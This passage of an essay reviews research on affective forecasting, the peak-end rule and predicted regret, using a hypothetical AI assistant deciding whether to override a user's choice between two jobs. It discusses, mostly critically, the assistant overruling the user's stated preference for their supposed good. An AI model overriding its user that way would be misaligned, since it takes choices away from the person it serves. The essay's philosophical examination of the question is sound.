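### How strong, how often, how long

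People may also be better at forecasting some aspects of a feeling than others. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) separated how strongly people feel about an event, how often they feel that way, and how much the event affects their mood. They tested only absolute accuracy, asking 643 students about an exam grade and 706 students and online workers about Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The election study excluded anyone who disliked both candidates or would have been happy with either.

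On nine-point scales, the students overestimated the strength of their feelings about the grade by 0.36 of a point, its effect on their mood by 0.55, and the frequency of the feelings by 1.16. When they were asked the usual question about their feelings in general, the error was 2.02. In the election study, the average error in people's forecasts of the strength of their feelings was only 0.04. They overestimated how much of the day they would spend in the expected mood, by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and about 18 points three weeks later. People may also forecast strength accurately over longer periods. Among the studies that found accurate forecasts of strength, Lench and colleagues cite Dore et al. (2016), which asked people how they would feel about the September 11 attacks years later.

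In further experiments, Lench and colleagues traced errors about frequency to changes in how often people thought about the event. This could make the user's errors about the two jobs unequal, since they may think about the salary less often than they expect, but they can feel tired without thinking about the job. A user could correctly predict how pleased they will be on payday and how bad they will feel when the alarm goes off, yet misjudge how much of the time they will feel each way. No study has tested this for pay and sleep.

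Forecasting errors are most likely to reverse the order of two options when people overestimate one and underestimate the other. Yang, Conner and Sheeran (2025), in *Foreseeing versus feeling*, asked 857 people how they expected eight health behaviours to feel, and asked again three months later how they had felt. People generally underestimated how good the behaviours would feel. Someone who expects too little from a healthy habit and too much from a purchase could easily put the two in the wrong order, even if neither error is large. People who forecast accurately also did more of the behaviours and were more motivated to continue. Their accurate forecasts may have led them to do more, but people reported what they had done and how it felt in the same survey, so it is equally possible that doing something regularly makes it feel more as one expects.

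*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) concerns people's forecasts of changes in their enduring psychological traits as well as their emotional reactions. A person choosing a job might also want to know whether it will make them more confident or more cynical. Researchers need to know what actually changes before they can judge such forecasts, and the evidence on elections is mixed. Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, note that some studies found lower well-being among the losing side while others found little change. For their own study, they surveyed equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans seven times, from three weeks before the vote to 16 weeks after, and asked about life satisfaction, meaning in life, self-esteem and optimism as well as feelings.

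### Whether people act on the error

A ranking error affects people's choices only if they choose by their forecasts. The best evidence that forecasting errors affect choices comes from a 2002 paper by Gilbert and Ebert. *Decisions and Revisions* examined whether people are happier with decisions they can reverse.

In one experiment, Harvard students took a short course in photography. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, printed two in the darkroom and had to give one up. The experimenter told some students that their choice was final because the print would leave for England at once. The others had several days in which to swap. Students who only predicted how they would feel expected the chance to swap to make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept. But those who could not swap grew fonder of their print, relative to the one they had given up, than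 those who could. The gap remained after the deadline for swapping had passed, and only one student had asked to swap.

To rule out the possibility that students with a final choice had simply chosen more carefully, Gilbert and Ebert offered other students one of two art posters and told them only after they had chosen whether they could exchange it. The results were the same. Students who could not exchange their poster came to like it more, those who had a month to exchange it did not, and students who were only predicting expected no difference. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start to make the best of a thing once they are stuck with it. For example, someone who cannot return a cramped sports car learns to enjoy how snug it is, while someone who can still return it keeps noticing how small it is.

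They then described both versions of the poster study to another group and asked which they would rather take part in. Most chose the version that let them change their minds, which had left others less satisfied, so this is a ranking error that altered a choice, or at least a stated preference.

This is still fairly weak support for premise 2. Fewer than 30 students in each experiment rated their actual liking, only a photograph and a poster were at stake, and the researchers measured preferences and satisfaction in different people. The forecasting error also played only an indirect part. People didn't expect a reversible choice to make them like the poster less, but nobody wanted it because they expected to like the poster more. As Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge, people have other reasons to keep their options open. For example, a buyer can learn a lot about owning a car by driving it for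 a few days. An assistant that applied the finding literally would make its users' decisions final to make them happier, and so prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

Career decisions are closer to the user's case. Researchers in California surveyed 178 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train for the next three to seven years. The students reported that forecasts of their feelings had mattered to their choice, and that they had relied more on how happy they expected to feel than on how often or how long they would feel that way. A similar survey of 404 undergraduates about choosing a college found the same pattern. These results support the part of premise 2 that connects forecasts to choices, to the extent that people know why they chose.

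But the medical students relied most on their forecasts of how strong their happiness would be, and these were also their most accurate. They predicted a strength of 7.64 on a nine-point scale, and the actual figure in the week after they learned where they were going was 7.53. They were less accurate about how long they would be in a happy mood, predicting 69% of the day when the actual figure was 62%. If people choose mainly by the forecasts they get right, their errors will distort fewer choices than the research on impact bias might suggest.

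Levine and colleagues defend choosing this way. They write that years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it, and their general mood may be much as it was before. Yet nobody would conclude that these parents should worry less about traffic when their other children go out to play. The example is persuasive for disasters but less so for a job, where a mild annoyance every morning can add up to more than an intense pleasure once a month. The medical students' accurate forecasts were also about a single evening shortly after the news, before the training had begun.

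How highly a student had ranked the hospital did not predict how satisfied they said they were three months into the training, once the researchers had allowed for how accurate the student's forecasts had been. The students may have ranked the hospitals badly, but it's also possible that the hospitals differed little in how satisfying they were, or that people made the best of wherever they ended up. Each student trained at only one hospital, so nobody can say how they would have felt at another. The user with two job offers will likewise take only one, so neither they nor anyone checking whether the assistant was right can say how they would have felt in the other job.

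Premise 2 is therefore plausible for some choices, especially those between different kinds of good, but an assistant can't infer it from the fact that people overestimate their feelings. To conclude that the user has ranked the two jobs wrongly, it would need to know how much this user overestimates the pleasure of the money, how much they misjudge the short nights, and how the two really compare. The research on impact bias provides none of these figures for pay and sleep. If the user overestimates the misery of short nights more than the pleasure of the money, correcting both errors would strengthen the case for the $140,000 job.

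## Experienced utility and remembered utility

Suppose an assistant could perfectly forecast how the user would feel in each job during every waking minute of the next three years. It would have more than a million ratings for each job, but it would still need a way to decide which job was better. It could add up the ratings or forecast what the user will think of each job looking back, and these two methods can favour different jobs.

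### Adding up the moments

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continually record a person's pleasure as the height of a curve. The amount of happiness between two dates would be the area under it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to assume for this to be the right measure. They call the height of the curve instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Zero stands for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Their measure of a whole episode is total utility, and it rests on three axioms:

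1. Adding a period of neutral feeling to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. If an episode has two parts, replacing one of them with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical conditions, these axioms imply that one episode is better than another exactly when it has the higher value of

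∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that converts ratings into amounts one can add. The conversion matters because a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4. The axioms require only that *v* never decreases and that it maps zero to zero. If the ratings are already evenly spaced, so that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, one can add them directly. A fourth axiom, which can replace the third, covers this case by requiring that raising the ratings of two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which is better.

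The theory depends most on the third axiom, which makes the value of each part independent of what comes before and after. That looks wrong for activities, since whether a strenuous walk is a better way to spend the afternoon than a book depends on whether one played tennis all morning. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that their theory adds up feelings, not activities. Someone worn out by tennis will enjoy the walk less, and the afternoon's ratings will already reflect that.

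The order of the moments therefore makes no difference. A bad year followed by a good one has the same total as the reverse, and next year's feelings count as much as today's. Feelings also count in proportion to how long they last. Suppose the $140,000 job brought two hours of delight a month and a hundred hours of mild tiredness, and the rest of the month was neutral. The delight would have to be more than fifty times as intense as the tiredness for the month's total to be above zero.

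An assistant that accepted all this would still have to choose a version of *v*, because the first three axioms allow many. One version might treat a single dreadful night as worse than a month of slight fatigue, another might not, and the ratings don't determine which is right.

### The peak-end rule

People don't seem to judge a past experience by adding up how they felt at each moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people 16 short films, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions with much the same content, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated how much pleasure or discomfort the film had given them overall.

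The overall ratings closely followed the average of the most intense moment and the last one, with a correlation of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for those two moments, the correlation between the ratings and the length of the film was practically zero. The first result is known as the peak-end rule, which says that people remember an episode as about as good or bad as the average of its peak and its end. The second is called duration neglect, because people give the length of an episode little or no weight when they judge it.

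Together they can make a worse episode seem milder. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged another person's discomfort from ratings that person had supposedly given every five minutes during an experience such as listening to loud drilling. One series of ratings was 2, 5, 8, and another was 2, 5, 8, 4.

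| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

The second episode is the first followed by five more minutes of discomfort, so it cannot be better under any choice of *v*. Yet the people in the experiment judged it much less unpleasant than the first.

Participants in the earlier study had judged a stranger's discomfort on paper, so the researchers then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to about 15°C without telling them. Half the students did the short trial first. All the students expected a third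 trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer trial. Twenty-one had felt the pain ease during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that ran up to 14, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. Only five of the 11 who had felt little or no improvement did. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because for those 11 the two trials had about the same peak and the same end. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 students chose the longer trial.

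Kahneman and his co-authors rejected the idea that the students knowingly accepted an extra half-minute of milder pain to get a better memory. Nothing the students said suggested this, and the researchers doubt that any of them would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds. Most knew which trial had lasted longer. One of them, after comparing the two, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". In unpublished experiments, people who saw a long and a short episode side by side on paper almost always picked the short one. The students in the cold-water experiment had no such comparison and picked the memory they disliked less.

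Practice may not help much either. Kahneman and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which people chose between hearing ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels and hearing the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66. They tended to choose the longer noise throughout a series of ten choices.

A user who has worked short nights for ten years knows far more about them than someone who has never tried them. But if the user's memory works like the students', they remember the worst weeks and the most recent ones, and have little idea how many ordinary tired mornings there were. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and his colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average. An assistant could ask its user both questions before offering its own forecast.

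### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. At a hospital in Toronto, 154 patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during the procedure. Afterwards, they rated the "total amount of pain experienced" on a ten-point scale.

Answering that question requires a total, and a total depends on duration. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, yet the correlation between their length and the patients' answers was only 0.03. The correlation with the average of peak and end was 0.67. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in discomfort.

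Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to change what patients remembered. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which version they were having. Those with the gentler ending rated the pain of their last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Looking back, they rated the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. They were also less likely to rank it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences that included two days in bed with the flu (8.3% against 14%).

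The researchers hoped that patients with better memories would be more willing to come back, since repeated screening can prevent deaths from cancer. Over about the next five years, 53% of those with the gentler ending had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found. The trial is also a weaker test of "more pain" than it sounds, because the procedures were nearly the same length in both groups, averaging 28 minutes against 27. It mainly shows that a milder ending leaves a milder memory.

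### How far the rule extends

People's memories of an experience also reflect its average intensity. In the 2003 trial, a patient's average pain during the procedure predicted their later rating better than their peak or final pain did (0.56, against 0.44 and 0.33). In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, peak and final discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered, while the total did not. Duration neglect therefore seems better supported than the exact peak-end formula. Someone who remembered the average would also prefer the longer episode in the table above, because the extra five minutes lower the average from 5 to 4.75.

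The broader evidence supports the peak-end rule. In *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled the research and found a large combined effect of peaks and ends. This effect held across the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effect of an episode's duration or of its beginning.

But these are mostly studies of short episodes, and a job lasts for years. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites earlier research which found that peaks and ends predict people's judgments less well as time passes. The change seems to come between three and seven weeks after the event, when people begin to rely less on its details and more on their general knowledge of it. The article also cites research on whole days in three national samples. The best predictor of how people judged a day was their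 average feeling, weighted by the time they spent on each activity, and they largely ignored how the day had ended. Since days are all the same length, people who judge them this way will rank them in much the same order as they would by total feeling.

Kahneman and colleagues cautioned that the people in their experiments were passive and that none of the episodes mixed pleasure with pain, as almost any job does. An assistant that predicted a user's memory of a three-year job from its best week and its last week would be applying the peak-end rule well outside the conditions in which researchers have tested it.

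Memory may still diverge from experience over three years, for a different reason. If people judge distant events by what they know about them, a user will judge an old job partly by its title, its salary and what it led to, which are weak evidence of how they felt on an ordinary workday.

### Two perfect forecasts

Kahneman described the conflict as one between two selves. According to *Memory Vs. Experience*, an Association for Psychological Science summary of one of his talks, the experiencing self lives through a succession of moments and the remembering self keeps the memories. Suppose each self had its own assistant, and both assistants knew exactly how the two jobs would go. For simplicity, suppose also that the user's feelings in each month are a single number between −10 and 10, and that memory follows the peak-end rule.

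| | $80,000 job | $140,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 35 months at 3 | 34 months at 2 |
| Month of a big promotion | none | 8 |
| Last month | 3 | 6 |
| Total over three years | 108 | 82 |
| Average of peak and end | 3 | 7 |

Only the first assistant has grounds to override the user if they ask for the $140,000 job, and only the second does if they ask for the $80,000 job. Each would say it was acting for the user's own good and on a flawless forecast. More data could not settle their disagreement, because they already make the same forecast for every month of both jobs.

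The figures are invented, but researchers have found similar gaps between how people's days feel and how they judge their lives. Knabe and his colleagues reported in 2010 that unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs. They enjoyed each activity less, but they spent none of the day at work, which most people enjoy less than their other activities. Yet unemployment greatly lowers life satisfaction. Kahneman and his colleagues similarly found that income predicted life satisfaction much better than it predicted day-to-day happiness, which depended mainly on whom people spent time with. An assistant that aimed for life satisfaction would probably favor the $140,000 job, while one that aimed for pleasant days would probably favor the job with reasonable hours. Regret is another backward-looking judgment, and it may differ from both.

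Doctors face a version of the same choice. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a few minutes of mild pain to a procedure if the only benefit is a better memory of it. Few patients would agree if the doctor described the plan to them. But the cold-water experiment suggests that most patients who had been through both versions would ask for the longer one again, and people usually consider first-hand experience a better basis for consent than a description. Respecting what patients want therefore doesn't settle the question, because what they want depends on when the doctor asks. The philosopher John Broome discussed the problem in *More pain or less?* (1996), and medical ethicists still debate it, as in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*.

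An assistant that overrides its user has to decide how much weight to give the experiencing self and the remembering self. If it only informs the user, it can leave that decision to them. For example, it can report that the $140,000 job will probably mean more tired days and that the user will probably be glad to have done it.

### Kahneman's change of mind

For years Kahneman thought it was clear that experience was real and that what people thought about it afterwards was a biased judgment. In print he and his co-authors were more guarded, but he spent much of the following decade trying to measure well-being as people live it. He helped develop the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each.

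The case for using experienced utility is strong for pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman point out that if a patient's daily injection hurts as much every time, having seven injections instead of nine spares the patient the pain of two, as does having three instead of five. The natural conclusion is that suffering adds up. People who neglect duration don't usually defend doing so. When someone points it out, they agree that an hour of pain is worse than a minute of it. An assistant that corrected for duration neglect could therefore say that it was applying its user's own standard.

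By 2018 Kahneman had left the field. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman explained that he had been interested in maximising experience, but "this doesn't seem to be what people want to do". He said they want to be satisfied with themselves and with their lives, which leads them in quite different directions. His answer fits evidence, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, that people sometimes knowingly choose what they expect to make them less happy. His second reason was that moments vanish as soon as they have happened, and memory is "the only thing we get to keep".

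Accounts differ on how far Kahneman changed his mind. *Wellbeing policy*, a friend's tribute published by the Economics Observatory, reports that he eventually came to see life satisfaction as the best measure. Kahneman himself said in 2022 that he had given up on happiness as the solution, but he had not adopted life satisfaction in its place. He said his theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves, and that he could not see how to fix it and went on to other things.

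His first reason does not easily justify overriding a preference. If an assistant should serve the remembering self because that is what people want, its authority comes from what they want. That reason gives it no grounds to overrule a user who says they would rather have pleasant days than a good story. Many people seem to have this preference. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose, about 60% preferred high life satisfaction and about 40% preferred to be happy from day to day.

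Dolan also objected that people's goals are a poor guide to the right measure because people predict their own feelings badly. This is a reasonable worry about someone who wants satisfaction because they expect it to feel good, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows how their days will feel and cares more about something else. Calling that person mistaken assumes that feelings are what count, which is the point in dispute.

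The point about memory is weaker than it first sounds because people also experience remembering. *Back to Bentham?* allows the value of a safari in Kenya to include the later evenings of slides and stories. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, develops the idea with a story Kahneman liked to tell. A man listening to a recording of a symphony heard a dreadful screech at the end and said it had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since the music had been glorious until then. Read observes that the man will go on feeling disappointed whenever he thinks of it, and that this disappointment belongs in the total too.

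A sum of moments can therefore give memories some weight, but only for the time a person spends on them, which varies a good deal. Kahneman said on Conversations with Tyler that he hardly ever looked at old photographs and had little empathy for people who relive their holidays. For someone like him, a job that was tedious to do but wonderful to remember would be a poor choice by the standard of experienced utility.

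### Lives that do not add up

Read has a more general doubt about the summing. He argues that we can call one episode better than another only if we know that what each adds to a life doesn't depend on what else is in that life. He could not think of an episode that clearly meets this condition, and he thinks colonoscopies certainly don't. He had a painful one as a doctoral student, and the thought of it still makes him double up in fear.

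A job is much less self-contained than a medical procedure. Three years in the $140,000 job would affect the user's next job, savings, health and perhaps whom they marry. An assistant could extend its forecast to include these effects, but they would have further effects of their own, and the only natural place to stop is the end of the user's life. Read suspects there are few cases, if any, where anyone can make the comparison with confidence.

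Even if an assistant could forecast the user's whole life, some people would deny that a life's value is the sum of its moments. Two careers could have the same monthly ratings in opposite orders, one climbing from exhaustion to contentment and the other sinking from contentment to exhaustion. They are equally good under the formal theory, but many people would prefer the first and would say that its hard years were worth more because of what they led to. This amounts to rejecting the third axiom, under which the value of those years can't depend on what came after.

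A defender of the theory can reply that the careers would not feel the same. The climb would involve hope and the decline would involve dread, and accurate ratings would include both. Anyone who imagines the climb as the happier career is therefore no longer imagining two careers with equal ratings. This probably explains part of the preference, but it can't explain why someone would prefer the life with the worse feelings.

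Read's example of such a preference is the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and got nothing for it. Minute by minute, his life may have been worse than that of a contented man who did nothing remarkable. He might still have chosen it, and Read doubts that any measure of pleasure and pain, however precise, could show that he chose well. Remembered utility doesn't support the choice either, since this van Gogh died without any success to look back on. An assistant trying to maximize either his experienced or his remembered utility would have had reason to talk him out of painting.

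## What predicted regret shows about a choice

An assistant could set both totals aside and ask whether the user will one day wish they had taken the other job. People often ask this about their own decisions. It also seems to let the assistant avoid choosing a theory of well-being, because the user's own later judgment is what counts.

### Regret, disappointment and mistakes

Regret is the unpleasant feeling of realizing that one would be better off now if one had chosen differently. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) describes it as unique among emotions in relying on this comparison with what might have been.

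People can be disappointed without comparing their choice to the alternative. If both employers cancel their bonuses, the user may be disappointed with the $140,000 job but has nothing to regret, because the other job's bonus was cancelled too. People can also be unhappy without regret. A user who took the money to pay for a parent's care may be exhausted for three years and still be sure they would do it again. And someone who sells a house for more than they hoped may still feel regret after hearing that a neighbour waited and got even more.

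Whether a person chose wrongly depends on what they had reason to believe at the time, not on whether they later regret the choice. Consider a bet with a 40% chance of winning $300 and a 60% chance of losing $100. It gains $60 on average (0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100), so it is a good bet for anyone who can afford to lose. Yet most people who take it will lose, and many of them will wish they hadn't taken it. By contrast, a man who drives home drunk on an empty road and never thinks of it again has made a terrible choice without regretting it. An assistant that relied only on the probability of regret would give bad advice about the bet, even if its forecast was correct.

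"Regret" can also mean a preference rather than a feeling. In *“I’ll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) uses it this way: a person regrets a choice if, all things considered, they wish they had not made it. Someone can feel a pang about a job they turned down without wishing they had taken it, or calmly judge, long after the feeling has gone, that they should have taken it. Psychologists have mostly measured the feeling, but the argument for overriding a choice depends on whether the person will wish they had chosen differently.

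### How well people predict regret

Most people expect to feel worse about just missing a train than about missing it by a wide margin. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) tested this expectation on subway riders. The riders predicted more regret and self-blame after a near miss, but those who had just missed a train felt no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. According to Innovations Report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*, riders who had expected to blame themselves blamed something else, such as badly posted subway maps.

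This resembles immune neglect, since the riders did not foresee how easily they would find an excuse. The researchers conclude that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they do not need. A user who takes the $140,000 job only because they fear they would regret turning down the money would lose sleep to avoid a regret that may be milder than they expect.

In a companion experiment, students arranged household products by price in two different ways and chose one arrangement to enter for a prize. They overestimated how much more they would regret losing if the arrangement they had rejected turned out to be correct. But the losers were also offered a small consolation prize, which Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected had reduced their regret.

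In a similar experiment without the consolation prize, participants marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line. Those who imagined losing narrowly averaged 104, while those who actually did averaged 146, so this time people expected too little regret. The losers were also more cautious in a later card game: 78% declined to risk their winnings for one more dollar, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined losing. However, the researchers excluded 12 of the 30 people who had narrowly lost, because those participants doubted that the games or prizes were genuine. Those 12 averaged only 95, and including them would have lowered the losers' average to about 125.

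Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, also found errors in both directions. People whose reasonably high offers in a negotiation unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who got better marks than they expected felt marginally more regret than predicted. Overprediction seems to be the more common error, but an assistant that scaled down every prediction of regret would sometimes be wrong.

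People may also misjudge the alternative they regret not choosing. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who suggest that people overestimate how attractive the runner-up was. A user in the $140,000 job can only imagine what the other one would have been like, and probably won't imagine drawbacks such as a difficult manager.

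### The date of the verdict

How much a person regrets a choice also depends on when they look back. In 1994 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long run, because regret about actions fades sooner. Kahneman objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. Their joint paper, *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998), settled part of the dispute. It found that regrets about actions mainly involved hot emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction involved wistfulness but also some despair.

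Later tests give the pattern weaker support. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study by Yeung and Feldman as mixed. They found smaller effects in three of the original designs and none in a fourth, which asked people about their own real decisions. Richardson and Gilovich tested the pattern again with about 2,600 people in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023). Silicon Canals reports that they found the shift over time, but that inaction did not clearly dominate people's lifetime regrets.

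A second pattern appears in choices between work and pleasure. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 air travellers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure, made either in the past week or at least five years earlier. On a seven-point scale, those who had chosen work regretted it more if the choice was long ago (3.4, against 2.0 for the past week), while those who had chosen pleasure regretted it less (1.4, against 2.2). The researchers suggest that guilt about having fun fades, while the feeling of having missed out lasts or grows.

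They found the same shift among students. Students looking back on a winter break that had just ended mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those looking back on the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Alumni remembering breaks from 40 years before felt this even more strongly. These studies compared different people at different distances in time and did not follow anyone's regret as it changed. A choice that someone still remembers after five years is also unlikely to be typical.

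The two patterns conflict if the user already has the $80,000 job and is thinking of leaving it. Moving is then the action, so by Gilovich and Medvec's account, regret about moving should fade and regret about staying should grow. But moving also means choosing work over leisure, and Keinan and Kivetz found that people regretted that choice more as time passed.

An assistant that is free to choose the date for which it predicts regret can therefore often determine whether a choice looks regrettable. Asking users about future regret can also influence them, because Keinan and Kivetz found that thinking about short-term regret moved people towards work and thinking about long-term regret moved them towards indulgence. Developers who train assistants on users' hindsight judgments also have to decide when to collect those judgments. Any single date would be hard to defend, so an assistant should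 forecast regret at several and let the user decide which matters most. Regret that it expects after a month, a year and ten years is much stronger evidence against a choice than regret it expects at only one of those times.

### Being glad afterwards

People also reason from the gladness they expect to feel later. In Harman's example, which is close to the user's, you choose between a job that pays a lot but takes 80 hours a week and one that pays enough to live on and leaves time for family. You realize that if you take the second job you will be glad you did, so you conclude that you should.

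She thinks this reasoning is often good, but that the principle that seems to support it is false. According to that principle, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and you will be in no worse position to judge it then, you should prefer it now. You should treat your future self as an expert. This may work for beliefs, since they always aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, which changes over time.

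Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had it. A mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited. Yet the girl should wait. Her love would make that preference reasonable later, but there is no child for her to love now, so she can't yet share it.

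Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better. Harman describes Mary, a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. An assistant that recommended the choice that would leave her gladder would wrongly recommend having the child.

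The user might meet their future spouse at the $140,000 job. Ten years later, they would neither regret taking the job nor want to undo the choice, whatever the job was like, because they love their spouse. Neither reaction would show whether the pay was worth the lost sleep.

Regret might mislead in the same way. Harman leaves open whether an experience could give someone a reasonable aversion to a choice that was right and turned out for the best. A possible example is a user who takes the $140,000 job to pay for a parent's care. The job pays for it, but three years among people who talk only about money leave the user loathing that world so much that they wish they had never entered it. The loathing is a real drawback, and an assistant that foresaw it should tell the user. But the user's later wish reflects how much the loathing matters to someone the job has changed, and by the standards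 they used when they chose the job, it did what they wanted.

Still, felt regret is better evidence about a choice than gladness is. Rationalization and attachment both make people glad of whatever they did, so regret that persists despite them is harder to explain away. This does not apply to predicted regret, because people making the prediction tend to leave out the processes that would prevent it.

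### When the choice changes the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices change people in ways they cannot evaluate in advance. Mathony and Messerli (2022) reconstruct her argument in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. To make a big decision authentically, a person imagines what each future would be like from the inside, gives each a value, and picks the option with the highest expected value. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, such as tasting a durian. It is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. Becoming a parent can be both, so a person can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like or how much they will value it once it has changed them.

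Paul proposes asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. The $140,000 job is probably a milder case. Most people who have held a job and slept badly can imagine more work and more bad sleep, though three years in the job could still change what they care about.

If Paul is right, one might expect people to make worse forecasts about transformative experiences than about others. Mathony and Messerli tested this by sorting the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had combined in 2012. After excluding those that did not fit, they had four studies of transformative experiences (926 participants) and 44 of other experiences (4,104 participants). People overestimated the effect on their happiness by almost the same amount in both groups (0.71 and 0.70 standard deviations). The difference was well within the 0.24 margin the researchers had set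 for treating the two as equivalent.

The result comes from only four studies, and the statistical test counted participants instead of studies, which makes the result look more precise than it is. The studies measured happiness, and people can predict their happiness accurately without foreseeing how their values will change. The result is some evidence against a special difficulty in forecasting happiness, but it is hardly evidence against Paul's point about changing preferences.

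People who can't imagine an experience can ask others who have had it. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman could decide rationally about motherhood this way. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may take this to show that having them was the right choice. An assistant that bases its forecasts on thousands of people's reports has the same problem. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that no such prediction can settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted future.

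If the user's values are going to change, someone has to decide which values should guide the choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In a simplified form, the value of a job is

*w*₁ × *u*(past) + *w*₂ × *u*(present) + *w*₃ × *u*(future)

Each *u* is how much that self values the job, and the weights add up to 1. The future self is the person the user would become in that job, so each job has a different future self. Past selves get some weight partly because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. For example, an earlier self may have studied for years to earn such an offer. The figures in the table are invented.

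| | $80,000 job | $140,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the past self | 4 | 8 |
| Value to the present self | 5 | 7 |
| Value to the future self in that job | 8 | 3 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Average with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The forecasts are the same in the last two rows, but the better job is different. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting the weights, and the method also needs a common scale for selves who value different things. The method does show that an assistant which overrides its user purely because they will regret their choice is giving all the weight to the future self and none to the person giving the instruction, though it does not tell the assistant which job to choose.

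### Approval after an override

Suppose the assistant turns down the $140,000 job, and a year later the user says the assistant was right. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines this kind of justification, in which one person decides for another and says "you'll be glad I did it". Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old French circus clown who blesses his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. Few people would think the clown's gratitude shows that his father was right.

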